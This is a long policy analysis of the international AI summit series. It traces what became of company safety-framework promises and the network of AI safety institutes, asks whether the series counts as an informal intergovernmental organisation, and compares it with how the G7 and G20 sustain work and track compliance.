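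According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies promised to assess risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would also set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the Paris summit.

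The deadline seems to have worked for most of the companies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found only three safety frameworks to compare in August 2024. By May 2025 there were 12, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). More than half of the 12 date from 2025, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which means many companies published close to the deadline or soon after it. Some might have done so anyway, because their models were improving and the EU was drafting a code of practice on the same subject. But without the deadline, a company with no plans for a framework would have had little reason to publish one in those particular months.

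The number of companies with safety frameworks stopped growing after the Paris summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public tracker of the commitments, still listed 12 in December 2025. It listed six companies without one: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral AI from France and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

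France hosted the summit at which Mistral's framework was due, and the UAE will host in 2028. Either government would be well placed to ask a company from its own country about a missing framework. Neither has a duty to ask, and a host that wants to attract AI investment has some reason not to.

Signing late was also easy. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, according to Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The other two Chinese companies must therefore have signed later, when the deadline was close or had passed. Neither had published a framework by the end of the year.

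The existing frameworks leave out some of what the companies promised. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares all 12. Nine set out conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight for halting development. So 12 of the 20 signatories had published no conditions for halting development, although the promise to halt it was the strongest in the Seoul text.

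It is also hard to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for doing so. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more critical of the wording, which was often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. Two companies, Anthropic and G42, have promised to commission outside reviews of whether they comply.

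The French hosts left the frameworks out of their programme, but work on them continued elsewhere. METR maintained its tracker. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define tiers of risk. California went further with a law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. That duty applies whether or not a summit host puts frameworks on the agenda. The law has much less effect on companies without significant business in California, which may include several of the eight that lack a full framework.

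The Seoul promise therefore had its greatest effect in the months around its deadline, and what happened later depended on legislators and researchers. Velasco and colleagues say the company commitments gave the EU code something to build on. If they are right, the summit made a lasting contribution, although neither the EU nor California needed another summit to continue the work.

### How the safety institutes stayed together

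The network of AI safety institutes grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent. Officials launched it at a meeting in San Francisco six months after the Seoul summit. Its founding text (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) set out four areas of work: research on risks, common methods for testing advanced models, shared approaches to interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

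The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy endorsed the Seoul statement but did not join under their own names, while Kenya joined without having endorsed it. Membership depends on having an institute or a government office that does this work. The network can therefore continue whatever subject the next summit host prefers, as long as its members keep funding their own staff.

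In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The founding text was about AI safety, including ways of reducing harm, but the network now concentrates more narrowly on how to measure what models can do.

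The change may also have had a political motive. After Vance's speech in Paris, a network with "safety" in its name might have had trouble keeping the American institute. The United States was still a member in the summer of 2026. If the new name helped keep it in the network, the change was probably worthwhile, since better tests are useful to governments that disagree about which risks matter most. But the members have given up a stated purpose that their leaders endorsed in Seoul, and no summit had to approve the change.

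Britain became the coordinator. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported what the members had agreed in San Diego. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and check performance in different languages. The post also listed five questions on which the members and the AI companies had not agreed, such as how much evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities.

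Five months after a planned meeting at the New Delhi summit, the network met again in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference. By then it had finished its first guidance document, which advises independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had each published a paper on one of the five open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan to work next on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

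This is the sort of work a secretariat would arrange between summits. Someone records the disagreements from one meeting, each member works on one, and the results are ready for a later meeting. The work is also fairly technical and uncontroversial, which makes it easier to continue. The members have mostly met alongside research conferences that their staff would attend anyway.

The network has weak links to the summits' hosts. India, Switzerland and the UAE, the hosts from 2026 to 2028, are not members. None of them can end the network's work by ignoring it, but none has staff in the group that knows most about testing advanced models. If the Swiss wanted a session on testing in Geneva, they would have to ask another government's institute for help. The British institute has described itself as coordinator only "in 2026", and it has not announced who will take over if Britain stops.

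### Funds and platforms after their launch

France and India launched projects with different organizational structures. Besides the public-interest AI platform, France launched Current AI, a foundation with the same purpose, which started with about $400 million in commitments from governments, charitable foundations and companies. As a foundation, it can hire staff and make grants without any summit host's permission. Its survival depends on its funders and on whether they pay what they promised.

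The money also makes a foundation independent of the governments that endorsed the platform. Its managers answer to its board and donors, so they can change its priorities without asking the signatories of the Paris statement, much as the safety institutes changed theirs.

The Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, also from Paris, has two UN agencies among its leaders, and because they have permanent staff, it could continue if France lost interest. The €200 billion investment fund that Ursula von der Leyen announced in Paris belongs to the European Union and does not depend on later hosts. The EU could have announced the fund anywhere, so it would be generous to count it as a result that the summit series has sustained.

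India's projects are at greater risk of lapsing. The New Delhi declaration names no members for its nine initiatives and guides, so it is unclear who would continue them. They would be fairly secure if the Indian IT ministry maintained them as part of its national programme, but no other endorser has agreed to take over if it does not.

A project isn't guaranteed to continue even if the next host helped to found it, either. India helped to found the Paris platform, but a year later its own declaration introduced a new set of voluntary projects instead. Hosts get more attention for launching projects than for reporting on those an earlier host launched, and this will be as true for Switzerland as it was for India. Governments that care about a project would do better to settle before the launch who will fund and run it than to hope for time on the next summit's programme.

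### From "Road to France" to "Road to Geneva"

Governments and outside groups also do preparatory work between summits. In November 2024 the British AI safety institute and GovAI held a "Road to France" conference on the companies' frameworks, where companies gave detailed updates on their progress three months before the deadline. Dennis and colleagues saw the conference as an additional checkpoint and hoped the Paris summit would provide the next one, in front of governments. The conference did more to follow up the Seoul promise than the Paris summit's official programme did.

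Switzerland's own series of events has a similar name, "Road to Geneva", but so far a different purpose. The events help collect ideas about what the Geneva summit should do, and they offer a chance to be heard to organisations that will never get a seat among the leaders.

The first was the Zurich meeting of 1 April 2026, a roundtable for invited guests at the AI conference GenAI Zürich. The ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss organisation that works on technology and peace, hosted it, and its head moderated the discussion with Reubi and Schneider, the two ambassadors preparing the summit. The foundation also asked for suggestions online and received 55 submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers, according to its *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event*.

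ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich combined the discussion and the submissions into a report. On 13 April, twelve days after the roundtable, they submitted it to the Plateforme Tripartite, the Swiss government's forum for consulting business and civil society on digital policy. The report groups recurring themes and practical proposals, and the two organisations state that it is not a representative survey. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* gives the same account of its origins.

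This gives the Swiss hosts a written record more than a year before their summit, which is more than most hosts have had. They published it, so the UAE can also read it before 2028. Participants spoke under the Chatham House rule, which allows others to use what was said without attributing it to anyone. That probably encouraged frank suggestions, but it also means outsiders can't check whose proposals the Swiss later adopted, or whether the consultation influenced the two priorities they announced in August.

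The Swiss asked participants about objectives and possible outcomes for Geneva. A review of earlier promises would need different questions for particular governments and companies, such as which frameworks are still missing and what became of the thresholds that ministers had planned to propose. Velasco and colleagues recommended meetings between summits partly "to track progress on prior summit commitments". "Road to Geneva" could include such a meeting, and because outside organisations can announce their own events, one of them could hold it without waiting for the government. It is unclear whether the companies would come. In November 2024 they faced a deadline, and a government institute co-hosted the meeting.

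### Jobs that still belong to nobody

The projects with staff have preserved a good deal of memory and expertise, much of it British. The UK AI Security Institute provides most of the Safety Report's secretariat, coordinates the network of institutes and co-hosted the conference on company frameworks, while the British government keeps the official list of signatories. Britain has become something like a part-time secretariat for the safety work that began at Bletchley and Seoul. No one appointed it to that role for the series, and it could give the role up without anyone having grounds to object.

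Other subjects have no comparable institutional memory. A Swiss official would have to ask the French what happened to the plan for observatories on AI and jobs, and ask the Indians about the Trusted AI Commons, and the teams in both countries may have moved on. This is partly because agendas have broadened, since a host with five or seven themes would need several institutions to look after them all.

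Deadlines can replace some of the reminders that a secretariat would send, but they depend on the date of the next summit. Velasco and colleagues argue that regular meetings kept participants accountable, citing the companies' promise to present their frameworks in Paris. But the gaps between summits have grown since they wrote this in January 2025, so a promise to deliver something "by the next summit" now gives everyone nearly twice as long. Bengio's team found a yearly report too slow for this field.

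A mandate is harder to replace. Under the Safety Report's rules, its staff may summarise evidence but not recommend policies, and no summit has asked them to check what governments have done. The institutes can write guidance for evaluators but cannot require anyone to follow it. Both groups would probably lose some of their members' trust if they began to grade governments, so giving them the task would be a mistake unless the governments concerned had agreed first.

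Record-keeping is left to any organization willing to do it. METR's tracker is the best public record of the company commitments, and the study of compliance reviews took its count from METR. But METR also introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, writes model frameworks and offers to help companies develop a policy. Nothing suggests that this has distorted its count, but a company such as IBM or Samsung could object to an advocate of these policies deciding that its document does not qualify. The companies never agreed on who would decide whether a document qualifies.

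Most importantly, the summits impose no duty to report back on earlier commitments. Eight of the 20 companies could miss the Paris deadline, or publish less than a full framework, without having to explain why at the next summit. Dennis and colleagues had suggested that companies give an update at every summit, which would at least have made gaps visible. California has since created a legal duty for the developers its law covers. Governments have no similar duty for their promises to one another, and the ministers who endorsed the Seoul statement have never had to account for the missing thresholds.

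## Is the series an international organisation at all?

The AI summit series has no treaty or secretariat, so it is not an international organisation of the traditional kind. But political scientists also count some groups of states that have neither, including the G7 and the G20, as international organisations. It matters whether the governments at AI summits are members of an organisation, because members have much more standing than conference guests to ask each other what they have done about a joint promise.

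### Four conditions for an informal organisation

Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, called such a group an informal intergovernmental organisation. It has to meet four conditions:

- The states share an explicit expectation about the group's purpose, without a binding agreement.
- They belong to the group explicitly, as members.
- They meet regularly.
- They have no independent secretariat, headquarters or permanent staff.

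Vabulas and Snidal later adjusted these conditions for a dataset in *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020). Meetings need only be "recurrent", which means that the states expect to meet again, even without a fixed schedule. Participants must also be senior enough to make political commitments for their governments, which excludes groups of technical officials.

They found 149 informal bodies, starting with the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers managed the aftermath of the Napoleonic Wars from 1815. These bodies are usually small, averaging 24 member states, and only 4 per cent have more than 100.

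In *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, Manulak and Snidal report that the number of informal bodies has risen from 27 to over 140 since 1990, while the number of formal organisations has risen only from 320 to 340. An earlier count, which E-International Relations took from the 2013 paper, shows a smaller rise, from 27 to 72 over three decades. The totals depend on how widely researchers search and what they include, but both show rapid growth.

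### Meetings and staff fit, members and purpose are doubtful

The AI series easily meets the condition about meetings. Governments have held four summits, and two more have hosts. The lengthening gaps between summits don't matter, because Vabulas and Snidal dropped the requirement of a regular schedule. In the Bletchley declaration, published by the UK government, the governments wrote, "We look forward to meeting again in 2024."

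The series also has no secretariat of its own. Vabulas and Snidal allow a rotating host to act as a temporary secretariat, and exclude a body only if it has a permanent office or hires its own permanent staff. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report doesn't count as the series' secretariat, because it doesn't organise summits.

Membership is a much harder condition to meet. Vabulas and Snidal count a state as a member if it attends meetings, shares in the group's activities and is generally seen by others as obliged to attend. They accept that membership may fluctuate, though most informal bodies have a fairly stable membership or grow slowly. The AI series had 28 countries at Bletchley, fewer at Seoul and, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, about 118 in New Delhi.

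The series is hard to classify as an international organisation because nobody can tell who belongs to it at any given time. The New Delhi summit had about 118 members if attendance makes a government a member, but 90 if endorsement does. Nor can anyone establish whether the United States left when it refused the Paris text and later rejoined, or was a dissenting member throughout. Fast growth alone would not disqualify the series, since the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal body that intercepts shipments of weapons of mass destruction, has grown sevenfold since 2003.

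The governments have avoided calling themselves an organisation. In New Delhi they called themselves "the participants from countries and international organizations", according to the text in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Even the 19 countries that have endorsed every text open to all participants would be an odd membership for an AI organisation, because they do not include the United States, China or Britain.

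The condition about purpose is easier to meet, at least in principle. A communiqué, a joint declaration or even a website can show that states share an expectation. Members may still want different things from the group. An earlier draft of Vabulas and Snidal's paper, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2011), gives the example of the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors meet. Saudi Arabia and Switzerland have different interests in banking, but both accept that the committee exists to improve supervision.

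AI summit hosts have no comparable agreement on what the series is for. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications calls Geneva "the fifth international summit dedicated to AI governance", but the previous host left the term "AI governance" out of the New Delhi Declaration. The hosts agree on little more than that the summits concern AI and should continue, which is not much of a purpose for an organisation.

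Vabulas and Snidal exclude public-private bodies such as the World Economic Forum, but this does not rule out the summit series, because states are still its primary participants. Companies joined the testing agreement at Bletchley, but only governments and intergovernmental bodies have endorsed the main declarations.

### A conference series with no end date

The 2011 draft ranks international arrangements by formality and places the conference series one step below the informal organisation. The table compares three of the draft's categories with the AI summits.

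| | Conference series | Informal organisation | Formal organisation | AI summit series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreed agenda and a shared aim of dialogue | Shared expectations | Treaty | Agenda set by each host |
| Participants | Guests, for the duration of the event | Member states | Member states | Guests of each host |
| Meetings | A limited number | Recurrent | Regular | Four held, two more announced |
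| Staff | Borrowed | No independent secretariat | Independent secretariat | The host's officials |
| Rules | Attempts to create some | Implicit | Written, including rules for changing the rules | A short-lived custom for choosing hosts |

In a note to their 2013 paper, Vabulas and Snidal write that people who attend a conference series are "invited guests to a discussion", and that such events exist largely to let others, including civil society groups, take part. Both points describe the AI summits well, especially those in Paris and New Delhi.

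In the rules for their 2020 dataset, Vabulas and Snidal exclude conference series that have an immediate, specific purpose and a limited duration, such as the international monetary conferences of the nineteenth century. The AI series does not fit that description perfectly, because it has no planned end, and it could be included under a generous reading of the rules. Vabulas and Snidal do include the Global Forum on Migration and Development, which developed and developing countries take turns hosting, with help from a small support unit in Geneva.

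The way governments make decisions at the summits weakens the case for calling the series an international organisation. *Soft Pooling* (2024), a chapter on informal organisations, distinguishes between states making decisions together and states giving an outside body the authority to act. In groups such as the G7, states make decisions together without giving authority to an outside body. Governments at AI summits do very little of either. The host writes the text, each government decides for itself whether to endorse it, and the participants do not collectively choose the agenda or the next host.

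"Conference series" is therefore the best label, provided one adds that the series is open-ended. Charles Roger and Sam Rowan, two other political scientists, use a broader definition of an informal organisation, but it would not change this conclusion. Their definition also includes bodies that have secretariats or that lower-level officials created, according to *The importance of rational institutionalism in the analysis of informal international institutions* (Roger, Snidal and Vabulas, 2023). The AI series already meets the stricter requirements on staff and seniority, so its problems with membership and purpose would remain.

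The series could also be called a loose network. Political scientists usually reserve the term "transgovernmental network" for officials, such as financial regulators or police investigators, who deal directly with their foreign counterparts. The term suits the AI safety institutes, whose staff compare testing methods, but it is a poor description of meetings of presidents and ministers.

The series' inner group at Bletchley and Seoul, made up of ten countries and the EU, briefly came close to being an informal organisation. It had fixed participants, a fairly clear purpose in testing advanced models, and no secretariat. If it had continued after Seoul, it would have fitted Vabulas and Snidal's conditions fairly well.

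Snidal has also written about the AI series directly. In the January 2025 memo, he, Velasco and their colleagues called it "an improvised sequence of summits" and recommended a more formal structure.

### Why governments avoid treaties and secretariats

In 1991 the political scientist Charles Lipson wrote that governments may make informal agreements to avoid visible pledges, avoid ratification at home, keep the freedom to change the terms, or reach a deal quickly. In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and Snidal argued that governments often choose non-binding forms because these suit the problem better, and not only because they can't get a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal apply similar reasoning to organisations, and add that an informal one gives its members more control over who learns what.

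The need for speed is a good explanation for why the AI series began without a treaty. Britain got 28 countries to endorse a declaration after about ten weeks of negotiation, which would hardly have been enough time to agree on the procedure for a treaty conference. Speed is a much weaker explanation for why the series still has no treaty, now that a host has a year or more to prepare.

Informality saves money for governments that only attend, because they pay no dues and support no international staff. Hosts can face a large expense, since there are no members to share the bill.

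Uncertainty about the technology is probably the best reason for keeping the series informal. A treaty definition of frontier AI from 2023 would need revising by now, and governments could spend years agreeing on the revision. They can adjust a non-binding promise as they learn more. But hosts have used this flexibility mainly to change what the summits cover, and ministers dropped the risk thresholds planned in Seoul instead of revising them.

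Control over information helps explain why Sunak kept the testing agreement at Bletchley to a small group, but it explains little else about the series. States often use informal bodies where secrecy matters, partly because they can talk without formal votes or a paper trail. In the Vabulas and Snidal dataset, 32 per cent of informal bodies deal mainly with security, against 4 per cent of formal organisations. But India opened its summit to the general public, so it was not keeping the series informal for the sake of secrecy.

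It is harder to tell whether governments were avoiding ratification, since no host has proposed a treaty for the series. The United States is the most plausible case. *Back to Basics* (Daugirdas and Linos, 2023) examines the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. When European governments wanted to turn it into a full international organisation in 2017 and 2018, American negotiators resisted, perhaps because they thought the Senate would almost certainly refuse to approve a treaty. An AI treaty would also need the Senate's approval.

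Roger argues that informal bodies have multiplied mainly because of domestic politics. In his account, treaties became harder to get through divided political systems, and independent agencies now conduct more of their own foreign relations. He limits this argument to advanced democracies since the Second World War. His point about agencies does not fit the AI summits, which prime ministers, presidents and their ministries created, but his point about political division fits better. A change of president kept the United States out of the Paris statement, and because the statement was not a treaty, the same administration could endorse the next text a year later.

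Power is another motive for using informal organisations. According to *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (2020), established powers use them to preserve their privileges while adapting to change, and rising powers use them to redistribute those privileges. Both happened in the AI series. Western governments and their partners limited the testing agreement to themselves, and India later used its turn as host to move the agenda towards access to AI for developing countries.

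These explanations mostly concern what a group of states gains from staying informal. In the AI series, the host of each summit gains the most. It can choose the subject and the guests and then present the result as its own, which would be harder if other members had a say. This explains better than speed or uncertainty why the series is still informal after four summits. It also means that the current and future hosts, the governments best placed to propose a firmer structure, would lose the most freedom under one.

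### What informality costs

Roger (2016) warned in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that many informal bodies may be poorly matched to the global problems they are meant to address. If governments choose an informal body because it suits their domestic politics, there is no reason to expect it to suit the problem.

Bodies without staff generally have poor institutional memory, and the problem gets worse with size. Vabulas and Snidal note that informal organisations are less effective than formal ones at coordinating large numbers of members, because they have no bureaucracy to do the work. A group of seven can rely on officials who know one another. The New Delhi Declaration has the support of almost four times as many countries as belong to the average informal body, and the officials who prepared it worked for a host whose turn is over.

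Accountability suffers too. In principle, a government that breaks a non-binding promise will be trusted less in later negotiations, but only if somebody notices. After the deadline for the companies' promises from Seoul, a civil society tracker listed six firms as having fully met them, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short, according to ITU. Nobody seems to have published a similar score for the governments that had promised risk thresholds by the same deadline.

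The lack of a paper trail helps diplomats speak freely, but it also makes decisions harder for outsiders to follow. India, for example, has never published its reasons for choosing Geneva for 2027. Still, the released Swiss papers on the bid show that an informal process does not have to be closed.

Critics of informality also argue that it favours powerful and well-staffed states. The membership data are consistent with this. The eight countries of the former G8 each belong to 47 to 59 informal organisations, more than any other state, while some small African, Caribbean and Pacific states belong to five to ten. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that African governments may prefer formal organisations because a central staff can give them technical help and offers careers to their officials. The AI summits have no central staff to provide these benefits.

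Practical barriers add to the disadvantage. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* points to visas and the cost of attending an event in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and recommends support for participants who need it. A standing body could have a travel fund, as many formal organisations do, but in the AI series each host decides whether to cover anyone's costs.

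Small states are not always worse off without a formal organisation, however. A government with few AI experts can endorse a declaration in days and takes on no obligations by doing so. Under a treaty, it would have to ratify, report and perhaps pay. The largest members can also dominate a formal organisation, even when each country has one vote. The stronger case for a secretariat is that it can give small delegations the papers and advice that large ones get from their own ministries.

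There is less evidence for these drawbacks than for why governments accept them. Roger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers were only beginning to study how effective, accountable and legitimate informal bodies are. The AI series can show that promises were lost under an informal arrangement, but there is no formal AI summit to compare it with.

### When informal bodies become formal

Informal bodies often acquire some of the structure their founders wanted to avoid. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 as a five-year project. It now has a permanent mandate, and by 2021 it had a secretariat of 65 people. Some 205 jurisdictions take part in its work, though not all as full members. Daugirdas and Linos reviewed a set of networks that scholars had praised in the early 2000s for being small and flexible, and interviewed a dozen negotiators and officials. Most of the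 networks had also acquired more structure.

Their explanation is that even a small group has to deal with outsiders. The task force needed cooperation from non-member states and backing from other international bodies. Russia went from the task force's blacklist in 2002 to full membership in 2003. In 2005, with Russian support, the UN Security Council urged all states to apply the task force's recommendations. Staff also want protection from the governments they monitor. When David Lewis resigned as the task force's executive secretary in 2021, he argued that a strong and independent secretariat was its best defence against domination by individual states.

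This sample probably overstates the trend, because scholars had singled out these networks for their success, and successful bodies have more reason to expand. The broader Vabulas and Snidal dataset gives a more mixed picture:

| What had happened to 149 informal bodies by 2017 | Number |
|---|---|
| Still informal | 94 |
| Added a permanent secretariat only | 21 |
| Adopted a treaty only | 4 |
| Added both | 11 |
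| Ended without a replacement | 19 |

About a quarter had therefore become more formal, while nearly two-thirds had stayed as they were. Full formalisation took more than 20 years on average, so the AI series' three years without a secretariat don't show that it will never have one. Gas-exporting countries moved faster, founding an informal forum in 2001 and making it a formal organisation in 2008.

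Vabulas and Snidal expect informal groups to formalise when participants become hard to organise or need someone to coordinate common rules. Their example is English football, where clubs agreed on a single set of rules in 1863 but kept arguing about them, and needed a standing association to manage the game as it grew.

The AI summit series is already hard to organise, with about 118 countries at the last summit. But the governments have not agreed on a common standard that needs regular interpretation or enforcement, so they need a permanent body less than the football clubs did. Some of the work that might create such a need has also moved to projects with their own staff, such as the Safety Report, which makes it easier for the summits to continue without a secretariat.

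The pressure to become more formal would rise if governments gave the series a continuing task, such as checking whether companies and countries keep their promises. That would require staff who stay in post when the host changes and who can criticise a host without losing their jobs. It might not require a treaty. Of the 36 bodies in the dataset that became more formal, 21 added only a secretariat. That route is also the least likely to need a vote in the US Senate.

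## How do the G7, G20 and similar forums keep going without a secretariat?

Leaders of what became the G7 first met in 1975, and leaders of the G20 in 2008. Neither group has a treaty or a secretariat, but both have an agreed way of choosing the next chair and officials who keep working between summits. The table compares them with three other forums. Two of these, the Council of the European Union and the UN climate conferences, have a treaty and permanent staff, so comparing them with the G7 and G20 helps to show how much a rotating chair can do by itself.

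| Forum | Who chairs next | What the chair decides | Who does the staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Fixed order of seven countries | Themes, guests, venue | The chair's officials and the members' sherpas |
| G20 | Turns among five regional groups | Priorities, working groups, guests | The chair's officials, with help from the OECD and other international bodies |
| Council of the EU | Order set by a Council decision until 2030 | Priorities for six months, within an 18-month programme | A permanent General Secretariat |
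| UN climate conferences | Turns among five regional groups | Venue, presidency team, political priorities | The secretariat in Bonn |
| Military AI summits (REAIM) | No published rule | Programme, guests, draft text | The host's officials |

### A fixed order in the G7

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part but never chairs. The presidency rotates every 1 January in an order that has barely changed in decades. France has it in 2026, the United States in 2027 and the United Kingdom in 2028. Each finance ministry can therefore budget for a summit years ahead, and a career diplomat may well work on two of them.

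The chair picks the themes, guests and venue, and its civil servants write the first drafts. Sherpas from all the members then meet several times a year to negotiate the texts. Velasco and colleagues write that the chair's small administrative team changes every year and that informal networks among officials provide continuity. They warn that such light arrangements can lead to patchy records and lost knowledge.

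Chairs often continue their predecessors' work, though they don't have to. Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit* notes that Canada built its 2025 agenda on Italy's priorities from the year before, such as the war in Ukraine and migration. But divisions between the United States and the other members kept the Kananaskis summit from producing the usual joint communiqué, and the leaders instead agreed on separate texts about narrower subjects, including quantum technology.

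The hosting order also depends on who the members are. Russia was due to host the 2014 summit of what was then the G8 in Sochi. After Russia annexed Crimea, the other seven members jointly suspended it and met in Brussels instead. They found the new venue within about three months.

### Regions, a troika and borrowed staff in the G20

The G20 has 21 members, including the EU and the African Union, so taking turns from a single list would mean very long waits. G20 leaders agreed in Cannes in 2011 to rotate the presidency among five regional groups. In practice, the countries in each group decide among themselves who takes the group's turn. The South African presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), which draws on a survey that 20 of the 21 members answered, found broad support for this system, though several members wanted a clearer order and more notice.

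The previous, current and next chairs form the G20's troika, which is meant to make up for the lack of a secretariat. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Trump's 2026 G20 Agenda*, the three organise and chair more than a hundred preparatory meetings. When the South African survey asked members whether they agreed that the rotating presidency and the troika had been effective in following up on past commitments, 45 per cent agreed, 15 per cent disagreed and 40 per cent were neutral. The large share of neutral answers suggests that the troika had made little impression on governments outside it.

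Some members wanted the three chairs in the troika to set joint goals covering several years. Many others objected that this could conflict with each presidency's right to set its own agenda. The troika therefore helps with handovers, while the current chair decides what to keep.

Two other arrangements seem to do more for continuity. One is a second chair alongside the presidency, which a few working groups have. The other is an action plan that covers more than one presidency. The anti-corruption group uses both, and several members credited its co-chairs with preserving continuity from year to year.

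The other method is to give the work to an organisation that already has staff. In 2013 G20 leaders endorsed a plan, drawn up at the OECD, to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to places with low taxes. By 2015 the plan had become a package of 15 measures. In 2016 the leaders welcomed a new body, which now has 147 members, to carry them out. More than 135 countries agreed on further tax rules in 2021, and the body reported on ten years of results in October 2025. The G20 changed its chair every year throughout, but the OECD's tax staff did not have to start again. Three-quarters of the members named the 2021 agreement among the G20's most effective initiatives.

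The OECD was also one of three "knowledge partners" that supported the South African review, so it contributed to a document that describes it favourably. However, the tax figures come from the members' own answers. A more serious problem is that China, India and several other G20 members do not belong to the OECD. Velasco and colleagues mention that the OECD's role in the G20 is controversial.

Governments also drift away from rules that nobody enforces. In 2010 the leaders agreed to invite no more than five guest countries to a summit. By 2025 nine countries had guest status, and only 35 per cent of members thought the arrangements for inviting guests were appropriate.

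### How many promises governments keep

Neither the G7 nor the G20 has an office that checks on all its promises, so volunteer researchers and students at the University of Toronto check some of the promises from each summit. They search public documents and news reports for what every member has done. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. The researchers convert an average score *S* into a percentage with the formula 50 × (*S* + 1).

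The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) found average compliance of 80 per cent for the G7 summit in Canada. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) found 70 per cent for the G20. The G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group publish these reports, and the long-run averages in the table come from their analyses.

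| | G7, Kananaskis 2025 | G20, Rio de Janeiro 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises made | 148 | 174 |
| Promises assessed | 20 | 13 |
| Average compliance | 80% | 70% |
| Scores of +1 (full compliance) | 106 of 160 | 135 of 272 |
| Highest-scoring member | EU, 95% | Brazil and EU, 92% |
| Lowest-scoring member | Japan, 65% | United States, 27% |
| Average over all summits | 78% | 71% |

These percentages count partial compliance, so a government that had started on every promise and finished none would score 50 per cent. Only half of the individual G20 scores and two-thirds of the G7 scores are for full compliance.

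The choice of promises probably raises the averages too. Wu and Kaur explain that a promise has to be measurable and possible to keep at least partly within a year, so vaguer or slower promises are less likely to be tested. Some of those chosen were still easy to keep. All the G7 members got full marks for being "determined to enhance border management and enforcement", which most of them would surely have done without a summit. The lowest G7 score, 31 per cent, was for one of the few promises to produce a particular document, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals.

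The studies therefore show how often governments act in line with their promises, but not how often they act because of them. Members were less positive in the South African survey, where only one in five rated the G20 as effective at carrying out and monitoring its commitments.

Among individual countries, Brazil shared first place for keeping the promises made at its own summit in Rio, and Canada came second for those made at Kananaskis, which suggests that hosts take their own texts seriously. The United States scored 27 per cent on the Rio promises because its government changed. Joe Biden's government made them in November 2024, and Donald Trump's took over two months later. The United States scored 73 per cent on the Kananaskis promises, which Trump's own government made.

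G7 compliance has also fallen, from 96 per cent for the 2023 summit to 92 and then 80. A fixed membership does not prevent such a decline, but it lets researchers track it by scoring the same members every year.

### What happened to the G20 troika in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the G20 presidency passed from South Africa to the United States. Under the usual arrangement, South Africa would have stayed in the troika for another year, beside the United States and Britain, the 2027 chair. The South African and US governments were already on very bad terms, and the United States had boycotted most of the South African meetings, including the leaders' summit in Johannesburg. According to the G20 Research Group (2025), it did accept a handover later that week, but only between junior officials and after the summit had ended.

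Trump announced in late November that he would not invite South Africa to the American meetings, and the formal notice came on 4 December. According to a South African diplomatic note quoted in Fabricius (2025), *SA formally asks fellow G20 members to object to its exclusion*, the notice said that South Africa would be left out of every G20 event in 2026, including the meetings of sherpas and ministers, and that the United States "will forego the troika format during its G20 presidency". The South African review, released the day after the notice, recommended keeping and strengthening the troika.

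The United States thus gave up the whole troika arrangement for the year, rather than just removing one country from it, and no other member could insist on keeping it. The leaders had formalised the troika in a declaration, but had given it no staff, budget or powers of its own.

South Africa asked the other members to object at the first sherpa meeting, in Washington on 15 and 16 December. Its sherpa, Zane Dangor, argued that the G20 could exclude a member only by consensus. The G20 had no charter to settle this. A source told Daily Maverick, a South African news site, that the EU, the African Union, Germany, France, Britain, China, Canada, Brazil and several others had spoken up for South Africa. Another source said the American sherpa had called the decision "final".

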